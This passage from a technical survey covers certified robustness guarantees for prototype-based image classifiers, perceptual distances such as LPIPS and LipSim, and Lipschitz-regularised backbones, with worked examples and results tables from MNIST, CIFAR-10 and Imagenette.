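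Other work concerns training. *Comparison of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization learning dynamic and numerical stability* (Boa, 2023) compares two ways of normalising GLVQ for adversarial robustness. Khan and colleagues put a GLVQ head on a deep backbone and trained the backbone not to magnify small changes, but they enforced this only at sampled points, so their reported robustness is empirical rather than certified.

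## Can a model that adds up evidence from many prototypes be certified?

A model that adds up evidence can be certified, but the proof must limit every similarity in the sum, not just two distances. In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a model called Classification-by-Components. The same reasoning gives a bound for ProtoPNet, but the bound is very small when an image closely matches a prototype.

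### Why the hypothesis margin is not enough

The theorems that Saralajew and colleagues proved in 2020 guarantee only that a prototype of the predicted class stays closest to the input. That isn't enough to determine which class a model predicts if it sums similarities to many prototypes.

For example, suppose the similarity at distance d is exp(−d) and every weight is 1. An image lies 1 away from the only prototype of class A. Class B has two prototypes at the same point, 1.7 away from the image in the opposite direction. A scores 0.368 and B scores 2 × 0.183, or 0.365, so the model outputs A. The hypothesis margin is 0.35. But if the image moves just 0.01 towards the B prototypes, A's score falls to 0.364 and B's rises to 0.369, so the model outputs B.

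### Evidence from present and absent components

Classification-by-Components (CBC), introduced in 2019, uses prototypes called components. These have no class labels, so every class can use all of them. Either the presence or the absence of a component in the image can count as evidence for a class.

In the 2024 version, each class c has two learned numbers for each component k. The weight w is the component's share of the evidence, and the weights of a class add up to 1. The requirement q, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the class needs the component to be present. The class probability is

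p(c) = Σ w × [q × D + (1 − q) × (1 − D)], summed over all components,

where D = exp(−d/s) is the similarity between the image and the component. Here d is their distance, and s is a learned scale that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

The following invented example computes the probability of a handwritten 7.

| Component | Weight w | Requirement q | Similarity D | Contribution |
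|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right corner | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Crossbar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The evidence for a 7 totals 0.82. The missing loop counts in favour of a 7. The crossbar contributes 0.10 whether or not it is present, because some people cross their sevens and others don't. A model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on small patches of MNIST digits learned two sets of weights for these writing styles. For the uncrossed 7, it used the upper right corner and the absence of round shapes as evidence.

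Absent components matter most when two classes differ in only one component. Suppose classes A and B share ten components, and A has one more. If only present components count as evidence, A can have eleven pieces of evidence and B only ten. If absent components also count, both can have eleven.

The revision fixes a flaw in the 2019 version. That version let components abstain, and a class could multiply all its evidence by the same factor without changing its probability. The model could therefore be completely confident on almost no evidence, and training often settled on poor solutions. In one MNIST model, several components were identical zeros, while none represented a 4, 5, 8 or 9. The model used nearly the same evidence for those four digits, so its choice between them was close to a guess.

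### The link to radial basis function networks

A radial basis function (RBF) network measures how close an input is to a set of learned centres, converts each distance into a similarity, and computes each class score as a weighted sum. Rearranging the CBC formula gives a sum of this kind:

p(c) = Σ w(1 − q) + Σ w(2q − 1) × D.

The first sum doesn't depend on the image. In the example it is 0.4, and the three similarities have weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0. CBC is therefore an RBF network with restricted weights, which a user can read as shares of evidence.

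According to Saralajew and colleagues, most part-prototype networks also have an RBF network as their head. They trace this design to LeNet-5, a digit recogniser from 1998. Because of this link, a robustness proof for CBC can also apply to RBF networks. They used their proof to derive what they describe as the first loss that optimises an RBF network's robustness.

### The simplest certificate

The proof is shortest when only the presence of components counts as evidence and all components have the same scale s. Let E be the evidence for the predicted class and E′ the evidence for the runner-up. Both are sums of similarities with non-negative weights.

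1. If the image changes by at most r, its distance to each component grows or shrinks by at most r.
2. Each similarity exp(−d/s) is therefore multiplied by a factor between exp(−r/s) and exp(r/s).
3. The same limits apply to the weighted sums. After the change, the predicted class has evidence of at least E × exp(−r/s), and the runner-up has at most E′ × exp(r/s).
4. The first number is larger than the second as long as

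r < (s/2) × ln(E/E′).

If two classes have evidence of 0.6 and 0.2 and s = 1, the certificate is ½ × ln 3, or about 0.55. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size brings the evidence for both classes to about 0.35.

If each class relies on a single component, E is exp(−d⁺/s) and E′ is exp(−d⁻/s), so the formula gives (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, which is the hypothesis margin. In the opening example, the formula gives ½ × ln(0.368/0.365), or about 0.003. This is also the true radius, because both classes' prototypes lie on one line with the image.

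### The three theorems

The first theorem of Saralajew and colleagues adds evidence from absent components, and it holds for distances that come from any norm. For each class, let a = wq be a component's weight as present evidence and b = w(1 − q) its weight as absent evidence. A prime marks the weights of a competing class. Three sums determine the certificate:

- F = Σ (a + b′) × D is the similarity that helps the predicted class.
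- G = Σ (b + a′) × D is the similarity that helps the competitor.
- B = Σ b − Σ b′ is the part that doesn't depend on the image.

The predicted class leads by F − G + B. After a change of size r, its lead is at least F × exp(−r/s) − G × exp(r/s) + B. This lower limit reaches zero at

R = s × ln[(B + √(B² + 4FG)) / (2G)].

The certificate is the smallest R over all competing classes, where s is the smallest scale of any component. The formula assumes that G is not zero, and a simpler one covers G = 0.

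For example, an image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two components, and s is 1. The competing class relies entirely on the second component. If the predicted class relies entirely on the first, R is 0.55, as before. If it instead gives 30% of its weight to the absence of the second component, then F = 0.42, G = 0.26 and B = 0.3, and R rises to 0.68.

The second theorem covers squared distances, which the standard Gaussian RBF network uses. If β is the distance from the image to the farthest component, the certificate is

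√(β²/9 + R/3) − β/3,

where R comes from the formula above but with similarities based on squared distances.

The third theorem covers the tangent distance, which GTLVQ also uses. With this distance, each component is a flat surface instead of a point, and the certificate is R/2.

### Results on MNIST

Saralajew and colleagues compared these models on MNIST with 20 components, or two prototypes per class for GLVQ and GTLVQ. "Robust CBC" is a CBC trained to enlarge its own certificate. The table gives accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 1, averaged over five runs. They attacked the models with AutoAttack and used hypothesis margins as the certificates for GLVQ and GTLVQ.

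| Model | Distances in training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | squared | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| CBC | squared | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Robust CBC | squared | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Robust CBC, tangent distance | squared | 91.9% | 70.8% | 1.6% |
| GLVQ | plain | 79.5% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| CBC | plain | 77.6% | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Robust CBC | plain | 83.7% | 61.3% | 35.0% |
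| Robust CBC, tangent distance | plain | 89.8% | 73.7% | 29.3% |
| GTLVQ | plain | 92.9% | 79.7% | 63.2% |

With squared distances, Robust CBC is more accurate than GLVQ on both unaltered and attacked images, but it certifies fewer than half as many images as GLVQ. With plain distances, it does better than GLVQ on all three measures, but it loses its lead in certified accuracy at larger attack sizes. At 1.58, it certifies 13.0% of images, compared with 14.7% for GLVQ.

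The comparison also understates how much robustness can be proven for GLVQ. The exact method for nearest prototype classifiers with straight-line distance would probably certify close to 59% here, since attacks on earlier GLVQ models came within one percentage point of the true figure. No exact method is available for CBC.

Training for a larger certificate can also make a model easier to fool. With squared distances, this training raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%.

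### Where the proofs lose ground

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the small certificates to repeated use of the triangle inequality. Each use assumes a worst case, and a single change to the image usually can't produce all the worst cases.

Squared distances make this problem much worse. A change of size r can raise a squared distance from d² to d² + 2dr + r², so the increase is largest for distant components. The second theorem treats every component as if it were as far away as the farthest one. Suppose two classes rely on one component each, at distances of 0.71 and 1.27, which gives similarities of 0.6 and 0.2 when s is 1. The hypothesis margin is 0.28, and the theorem certifies 0.18. Adding a third component at distance 10 lowers the certificate to 0.03, even though that component's similarity is practically zero.

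Using the smallest scale for every component has a similar effect, because one component with a very small s reduces the certificate for the whole model. When all components shared one scale, the ordinary CBC with plain distances certified 36.0% of the test images instead of 23.8%. Part of this gain came from clean accuracy, which rose from 77.6% to 82.6%. This model wasn't trained specifically for robustness, yet it certified slightly more images than Robust CBC. Saralajew and colleagues couldn't explain why. They suspected that training had turned it into something close to a nearest prototype classifier, but they found robust models for which this wasn't true.

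Two improvements, which are not in the paper, follow from short arguments.

The first concerns components that both classes use. The theorem allows such a component's similarity to fall for the predicted class while rising for the competitor, which is impossible. Subtracting one class's weights from the other's before applying the limits avoids this. Suppose both classes give a weight of 0.8 to a shared component with similarity 0.5. Each gives its remaining 0.2 to a component of its own, with similarity 0.6 for the predicted class and 0.2 for the competitor. The evidence is then 0.52 for the predicted class and 0.44 for the competitor, so the theorem certifies 0.08 when s is 1. After subtraction, the evidence is 0.12 against 0.04, and the certificate is 0.55. This version also works for RBF networks with unrestricted weights, for which the paper gives no certificates.

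The second concerns the tangent distance. When the image moves by r, its distance to the surface grows by at most r, because the original closest point is still on the surface and is at most r farther away. The same argument in reverse shows that the distance shrinks by at most r. The proof allows a change of 2r because it lets the closest point move by r as well. The certificate can therefore be R instead of R/2. Robust CBC with plain tangent distances certifies 61.0% of the test images at size 0.5, so it would also certify 61.0% at size 1, where the table lists 29.3%. The corrected figure is close to GTLVQ's 63.2%.

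### A bound for the ProtoPNet head

ProtoPNet scores each prototype by its best match among all patches of the image, using the similarity log((d² + 1)/(d² + e)). The following derivation adapts the worst-case check that Soria and colleagues use to find sufficient explanations, but is not itself from a published paper.

Suppose an attacker can move every patch by at most r in feature space.

1. The distance between any patch and any prototype changes by at most r. The smallest distance from a prototype to any patch, D, therefore also changes by at most r, even if a different patch becomes the closest.
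2. Similarity falls as distance grows. If g(d) is the similarity at distance d, the prototype's new score lies between g(D + r) and g(D − r), or g(0) if r is larger than D.
3. For the predicted class and one competitor, subtract the competitor's weight for each prototype from the predicted class's weight. Where the result is positive, use the lowest possible score for the prototype. Where it is negative, use the highest.
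4. Add up the results. If the total is positive for every competitor, the predicted class can't change.

The worst-case total falls as r grows, so a computer can find the largest safe r by repeatedly halving an interval. Chen and colleagues proved a related bound for prototypes that move during projection, but they had to assume that the closest patch stays the same, an assumption that Step 1 removes.

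The earlier example with two bird species shows how small the guaranteed radius can be. The prototypes of species A are both 0.2 away from their closest patches, and those of species B are 0.1 and 0.5 away. With e = 0.0001, A leads by 6.51 to 6.21, but the bound guarantees this prediction only up to r = 0.007. The bound is not very loose, because an attacker who moves the two matching patches in the best directions needs only about 0.009 to change the prediction. A nearest prototype classifier would output B for the same image, with a hypothesis margin of 0.05.

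### The steep slope near a prototype

The slope of the similarity explains the small bound. Ignoring its sign, it is

2d(1 − e) / ((d² + 1)(d² + e)).

When e is small, the slope is steepest near d = √e, where it is about 1/√e. For e = 0.0001, the slope is about 100 at d = 0.01. Halving a patch's distance to a prototype, from 0.02 to 0.01, then raises the similarity by 0.92. By comparison, the slope of exp(−d/s) never exceeds 1/s.

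The steepest slope depends on e, and 0.0001 is an assumed value. Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between a woodpecker's head and a prototype, and the formula can't give more than log(1/e). So e can be at most about 0.0015, and the steepest slope must be at least about 26. If e is 0.0001, the head was 0.04 away from the prototype, where the slope is about 50. With the same e, the similarity of 4.392 for the bird's wing corresponds to a distance of 0.11 and a slope of about 18.

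A simple formula covers every image. With ten prototypes per class, a weight of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others, a movement of r changes each class score by at most 10 × 100 × r. The prediction cannot change while r is less than the gap between the two highest scores divided by 2,000, so even a gap of 10 guarantees the prediction only for movements smaller than 0.005.

Other similarity functions are less steep. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replace ProtoPNet's distance with one based on angles. They report that this makes training much less sensitive to its settings, which is a different kind of robustness from resistance to attacks. Using angles would also help with certification, because if patches and prototypes have length 1, moving a patch by r changes its cosine similarity by at most r.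 However, a small movement before the model rescales patches to length 1 can turn a short patch vector through a large angle.

### Guarantees in pixels and in features

All these bounds hold only in the space where the model measures distances. The CBC models in the MNIST table compare pixels directly, so their certificates apply to the image. For a deep CBC or a ProtoPNet, the same calculation gives only a distance the features can move without changing the prediction, so it doesn't by itself guarantee robustness to changes in the pixels.

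The three theorems don't cover the deep CBC that reached 87.8% on CUB-200, even in feature space, because it uses PIP-Net's similarity, a dot product followed by softmax, instead of exp(−d/s). Saralajew and colleagues couldn't reliably train a deep version with exponential similarities, because the scales sometimes became so small that the components stopped learning.

A similar proof is possible for the softmax version, although the paper doesn't give one. If a patch moves by r, each of its similarities changes by a factor of at most exp(rL), where L is the largest distance between any two prototypes. The first theorem's formula then applies with s = 1/L, but the guarantee again covers only movements in feature space.

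## Can decisions be certified against changes measured by a perceptual distance?

A guarantee in feature space would be more useful if distances there matched how different two images look to people. In 2022, Voráček and Hein built a prototype classifier on LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgments of similarity, and certified 40.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. But tiny pixel changes still caused misclassifications, because they can produce large LPIPS distances.

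### Why pixel distance suits photographs badly

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its appearance considerably but changes its pixels little in the ℓ2 norm. Shifting a striped pattern produces a large ℓ2 change but looks almost the same. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) compared attacks that change pixel values, recolour an image, bend its shapes or alter its JPEG encoding. Attacks that were about equally noticeable had very different pixel distances, so no single limit on pixel distance suits them all.

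To find a better measure, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. In their main test, people saw a small image and two distorted versions, and chose the one closer to the original. Distances between the features of deep networks predicted these choices better than older formulas did, even though the networks had learned other tasks, such as classifying photographs. Networks with random weights did much worse.

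In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) selected 12,227 of these comparisons in which everyone had made the same choice. LPIPS with AlexNet matched that choice in 92.4% of them, and ℓ2 pixel distance in 79.7%.

### LPIPS is a straight-line distance between features

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares two images as follows:

1. A fixed network, usually AlexNet, processes both images. At each position in several of its layers, it produces a vector with one number per channel.
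2. Each vector is rescaled to length 1, then divided by the square root of the number of positions in its layer. Every layer therefore has the same total weight.
3. All the vectors of an image x together form one long list, φ(x). The distance between images x and y is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂.

The original version also multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out and tested whether the unweighted distance still matched what people see. Participants saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, then said whether the two images were the same. Across the types and sizes of attack, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

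Voráček and Hein used the same unweighted version of LPIPS. It is ordinary ℓ2 distance in feature space, so the boundary between two prototypes is flat there and the hyperplane formula gives a certificate in LPIPS units. Training keeps AlexNet fixed and moves only the prototypes. They can move anywhere in feature space, including to points that don't correspond to any image, so there may be no picture of a prototype to show a user.

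### Ruling out impossible features

The hyperplane formula assumes that an attacker can give an image any features. But the rescaling fixes the length of each feature vector, so each one lies on a sphere, and AlexNet's features are never negative. The closest point on the boundary often violates these conditions, and when it does, no image can reach it.

For example, suppose there is one layer with one position and two channels, so the features of every image lie on a quarter circle of radius 1. The prototype of class A is at (1, 0), the prototype of class B is at (0.2, 0), and the image has features (1, 0). The boundary is the line where the first feature equals 0.6, so the hyperplane formula gives a radius of 0.4. But the closest boundary point, (0.6, 0), is not on the quarter circle. The only boundary point on the quarter circle is (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.89 away from the image's features.

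Finding the closest permitted point is difficult with thousands of positions. The set of permitted points isn't convex, because a point halfway between two points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, not on it. Voráček and Hein therefore compute a lower bound from the dual problem.

Let z be the image's features, u the features of an altered image, and L the number of layers. Both z and u have squared length L, so

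‖u − z‖² = 2L − 2 u · z.

A lower bound on the distance therefore requires an upper bound on the dot product u · z. Let w⁺ be a prototype of the predicted class and w⁻ one of another class, and define v = w⁻ − w⁺ and b = (‖w⁺‖² − ‖w⁻‖²)/2. The altered image is at least as close to w⁻ as to w⁺ exactly when u · v + b ≥ 0. For such an image and any number λ ≥ 0,

u · z ≤ u · z + λ(u · v + b) = u · (z + λv) + λb.

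The right-hand side is easy to maximise over all permitted u, because each position can be treated separately. At each one, the best u points in the direction of z + λv after any negative entries have been replaced by zero. This gives the upper bound

S(λ) = Σ r‖(z + λv)⁺‖₂ + λb,

where the sum runs over all positions in all layers, r is the fixed length of the vector at each position, and the raised plus sign means that negative entries become zero. The LPIPS distance to the altered image is therefore at least √(2L − 2S(λ)).

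Every λ gives a valid bound, and a simple one-dimensional search finds the best one. In the example, v = (−0.8, 0) and b = 0.48. The best choice is λ = 1.25, which gives S = 0.6 and a bound of √0.8, or 0.89, the exact distance. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs of v and b reversed, which would make the bound zero for every correctly classified image.)

The bound may be smaller than the distance to the closest permitted point. Some permitted points, which are combinations of non-negative features on these spheres, also don't correspond to any image. Both effects can only make the certified distance smaller than necessary, so the certificate remains valid.

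### Results on CIFAR-10

Voráček and Hein compared their classifier, Perceptual-PNPC, with a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples within an LPIPS limit. The LPA attack searches for a misclassified image while penalising any LPIPS distance beyond the limit, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 0.5 in their test.

| Model | Unaltered images | Under LPA | Certified |
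|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual-PNPC | 80.3% | 70.3% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-50 with perceptual adversarial training | 71.6% | 9.8% | – |

Perceptual-PNPC's certified accuracy was more than four times the ResNet's accuracy under attack. Perceptual-PNPC was also far more accurate on unaltered images than the pixel-based PNPC, which reached 49.2%. Certified accuracy was much lower when the hyperplane formula was used without the conditions on the features.

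However, the comparison favours Perceptual-PNPC because its decisions depend on the same kind of distance that limits the attacker. An LPIPS limit directly restricts how much its features can change, whereas the ResNet computes its own features, which may change considerably even when the LPIPS distance is small.

Voráček and Hein described these as the first certificates for LPIPS. Later work has also used LPIPS limits for empirical tests. For example, *MultiRobustBench* (2023) measures accuracy under LPA and a second LPIPS attack but doesn't certify the models against them.

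### Small pixel changes outside the guarantee

Voráček and Hein also attacked Perceptual-PNPC with ordinary pixel limits:

| Norm | Accuracy under attack at increasing limits |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 49% at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255, 0% at 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | 51% at 0.14, 29% at 0.25, 5% at 0.5, 0% at 1 |

The certificates cover only altered images within a given LPIPS distance, so these results don't contradict them. Under a pixel attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the classifier got 2% of the images right, although 40.5% had been correctly classified with a certificate of the required size. If both figures are for the same test images and the LPIPS limit was 0.5, then at least 38.5% of the images had a valid certificate but were misclassified after the attack. Each of these altered images must have been more than 0.5 from the original in LPIPS, even though no colour value had changed by more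 than four levels on the 8-bit scale.

The ResNet-50 did better against pixel attacks, with 28.7% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 33.3% at an ℓ2 limit of 1. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that training against LPIPS attacks also protects against other kinds. Perceptual-PNPC is much more robust in LPIPS but lacks this protection, so Voráček and Hein consider it an open question whether LPIPS robustness generally carries over to other attacks.

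### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can target it directly. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for pixel changes that maximized the LPIPS distance. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the changes were almost invisible, but nearly all the photographs they tested had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals. They used the version of LPIPS with learned weights, so their distances aren't exactly comparable with those for Perceptual-PNPC.

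Ghildyal and Liu tested several distances on the comparisons where people had agreed. They altered the image that was closer to the original to make the distance rank it as farther. Their PGD attack could change each colour value by up to about 4/255, and a separate attack could change only one pixel. The table gives the share of rankings they reversed, among those that had matched the human choice. SSIM is an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while DISTS is a newer distance based on deep features.

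| Distance | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched people's choices better than ℓ2 on unaltered images but was much easier to manipulate. This is compatible with the high correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues found, because most of their attacks targeted a classifier, not the distance.

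A perceptual distance can also rate two images as similar when they look different to a person. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started with a grey image and adjusted it until its features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, resembled those of a photograph. The result looked like noise to a person. A certificate based on such a distance could therefore cover images that look nothing like the original.

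R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on adversarial examples, is harder to manipulate but has no guarantee.

### Perceptual distances with proven stability

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a perceptual distance with a proven limit on how much a pixel change can affect it. It trains a network to imitate the features of DreamSim, a more recent perceptual distance that combines three large vision networks. The trained network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the ℓ2 change in its features is never larger than the ℓ2 change in the pixels. LipSim rescales the features to length 1 and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. A pixel change of ℓ2 size s can therefore change this distance by at most s.

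The network also gives a certified radius for which of two images is closer to a reference image. The radius is the difference between their distances from the reference, divided by the ℓ2 distance between their features. For example, if the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the features are 0.8 apart, the ranking can't change until the reference image changes by at least 0.25. For features of length 1, this matches the hyperplane formula with the two images as prototypes, but here the radius also holds for changes to the pixels.

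The next table shows how often each distance matched human judgments on NIGHTS, a dataset of such comparisons, when an attacker altered the reference image within an ℓ2 limit.

| Distance | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

The certified figures are much lower. LipSim had 85.6% accuracy on unaltered images, and its certified accuracy was 62.9% at a limit of 36/255, 35.4% at 72/255 and 11.2% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Training with a larger margin raised the certified figures to 66.4%, 44.9% and 23.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 82.9%.

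Ghazanfari and colleagues also discuss earlier methods that compute certificates for perceptual distances by adding random noise to an image many times. They criticise these methods as slow and their bounds as loose, partly because many perceptual distances violate the triangle inequality.

Perceptual distances without a guarantee can do much better under attack. Croce and colleagues trained CLIP on adversarial examples and used its features as a distance. On NIGHTS, one version matched human judgments on 92.3% of unaltered comparisons and 78.5% under ℓ2 attacks of size 3. The most robust version of LipSim scored 85.1% and 53.1% in the same test. Adversarial training also raised CLIP's score on unaltered comparisons from 87.2% to 92.3%.

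They also used these perceptual distances in a nearest-neighbour classifier to detect pornographic images, giving each image the class of the most similar of 1,500 stored examples. The attacker tried to make unsafe images pass as safe by changing each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Distance | Unsafe images detected, unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% |
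| LipSim | 65.8% | 26.2% |
| CLIP with adversarial training | 92.2% | 75.0% |

The attacker knew the network but not the stored examples, so an attacker with full knowledge might do better. LipSim's proof would allow certificates for this kind of detector, but the detector missed about a third of the unsafe images even without an attack.

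## Can a guarantee on features be carried back to the pixels?

A guarantee on features also holds for pixels if there is a proven limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much the backbone can magnify a change to the image. The proof takes three lines, but ordinary deep networks have no useful limit of this kind. In 2026, Khan and colleagues trained a deep prototype classifier to magnify changes less. This made it harder to fool on MNIST but didn't provide a proof.

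### The composition result

A backbone φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for all images x and x′,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose the head gives the same class to all features within a distance r of φ(x). Then no change to the image smaller than r/L can alter the predicted class:

1. The attacker replaces x with an image x′ that is less than r/L away.
2. The features move by at most L times that distance, which is less than r.
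3. The head therefore outputs the same class.

For example, suppose the features of an image are at (1, 3) and the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The hypothesis margin is 0.54. If L is 2, the certificate in pixel space is 0.54/2 = 0.27. The exact distance to the boundary in feature space is 1, which gives a larger certificate of 0.5.

Khan and colleagues state this result as a theorem and admit that it is "somewhat trivial", but it applies to any head with a guarantee in feature space. In the earlier example with two bird species, the bound for the ProtoPNet head held up to r = 0.007. Even with a good backbone (L = 1), the pixel certificate would be only 0.007, which is less than two steps on the 8-bit scale in one colour value of one pixel.

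The limit on the backbone needs to hold only near the image. Suppose L is 2 over all images but 0.9 within a distance of 0.4 from x. Dividing 0.54 by 0.9 gives 0.6, but the lower constant applies only up to 0.4, so the certificate is 0.4. This is still larger than the 0.27 that the global constant gives.

Rescaling the features and prototypes together changes neither the decisions nor the certificate. Halving them all in the first example reduces L from 2 to 1 and the margin from 0.54 to 0.27, so the certificate stays at 0.27.

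### Lipschitz training with random noise

For each training image x, Khan and colleagues made a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They then penalised the backbone if it moved the two too far apart:

penalty = max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² × ‖x − y‖²).

Training minimised the cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of these penalties. The main experiments used L = 0.032 and λ = 10. On MNIST, with σ = 0.1, a neighbour is typically about 2.8 away from the original, so the penalty starts when the features move more than about 0.09. The method adds only one pass through the network per batch, whereas adversarial training needs several to construct its altered images.

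The study used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, with its images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For each dataset, Khan and colleagues trained two small convolutional backbones, one with the penalty and one without, each together with a linear head. They then froze each backbone and fitted two other heads to its features: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to keep its boundary far from the training examples, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The prototypes started as random training images.

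The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, averaged over five runs that each held out a different fifth of the training data.

| Head | Backbone | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | standard | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Linear | Lipschitz | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| SVM | standard | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| SVM | Lipschitz | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| GLVQ | standard | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
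| GLVQ | Lipschitz | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |

Lipschitz training did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced accuracy by two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by eight to ten on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop on Imagenette to slower learning, since all backbones trained for the same 50 passes through the data.

### Large gains on digits, small ones on photographs

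On MNIST, Lipschitz-GLVQ kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20, while every model with a standard backbone fell to nearly zero. Under the weaker FGSM attack, it kept about 81% at 0.20 and 43% at 0.40. Fooling Lipschitz-GLVQ with the Carlini-Wagner attack took an average ℓ2 change of 2.93, compared with 1.57 for GLVQ with a standard backbone. For the linear and SVM heads, Lipschitz training raised the average change from 0.91 to 1.79.

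The benefit was much smaller on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average Carlini-Wagner distance for GLVQ was 0.194 with either backbone. On Imagenette it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within the variation between runs. The same measurement for the standard linear model, which does not use the penalty, changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs. Lipschitz-SVM did best under PGD on Imagenette, while Lipschitz-GLVQ did best under stronger FGSM attacks, with 10.8% accuracy at the largest limit, 0.067.

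The paper is inconsistent about how much the linear and SVM heads gained. According to its results section, both did clearly better with the Lipschitz backbone on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette when attacks were small. According to its discussion section, they improved only on MNIST, with no gain on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse results on Imagenette under stronger attacks. The two sections would be compatible if the discussion referred only to larger attacks, but it doesn't include that condition for CIFAR-10.

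Khan and colleagues conclude that the head mattered more than the penalty, because GLVQ was generally harder to fool than the other heads on the same features. They attribute this to GLVQ's hypothesis margin, which they say a linear head lacks. But with one prototype per class, a GLVQ head is a linear classifier, because the boundary between two prototypes is flat. The composition result therefore applies to all three heads, which differ only in where their boundaries lie.

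GLVQ may have placed its boundaries better, but the attacks also differed. FGSM and PGD used the GLVQ loss against the GLVQ heads and cross-entropy against the others, and one loss may produce stronger attacks than the other. Converting the GLVQ head into an equivalent linear layer and attacking it with cross-entropy would help separate the two explanations. Khan and colleagues report making a related mistake in preliminary experiments, when they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss used for the attack. This made the model look much more robust than it was.

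PGD used one random start per image, and AutoAttack remains to be tried, so stronger attacks might lower the figures further.

### Why sampling doesn't give a certificate

The composition result requires a limit that holds in every direction in which an attacker could change the image. The penalty covers only random directions around training images, and the backbone often exceeded the limit even in those directions. The next table shows how often this happened at the end of training. "Average stretch" is the distance between the features of an image and those of its noisy neighbour, divided by the distance between the two images.

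| Dataset | λ | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
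| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

At the chosen setting of λ = 10, the constraint failed for 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. A heavier penalty reduced the failures but made the model far less accurate on photographs.

Even if no sampled pair had exceeded the limit, the guarantee would be unproven, because a sample can't show how large the maximum stretch is. Consider a backbone that copies one pixel of a 784-pixel image and ignores the rest. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because changing that pixel changes the output by the same amount. But random noise spreads over all the pixels, so the average stretch is only 0.0285, almost the same as the 0.028 measured on MNIST. An attacker would change only the copied pixel, which gives a stretch of 1.

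The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the true constant. A linear backbone with 784 inputs, 16 outputs and an average stretch of 0.028 has a Lipschitz constant between about 0.2 and 1, or 6 to 31 times the target of 0.032. The real backbone isn't linear, so its constant may lie outside this range.

A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. If it divides all its features by ten while the linear head multiplies its weights by ten, the class scores stay the same but the stretch falls by a factor of ten. This rescaling can't fully explain the results on MNIST, where the models did become harder to fool, but it might partly explain why the penalty achieved so little on CIFAR-10.

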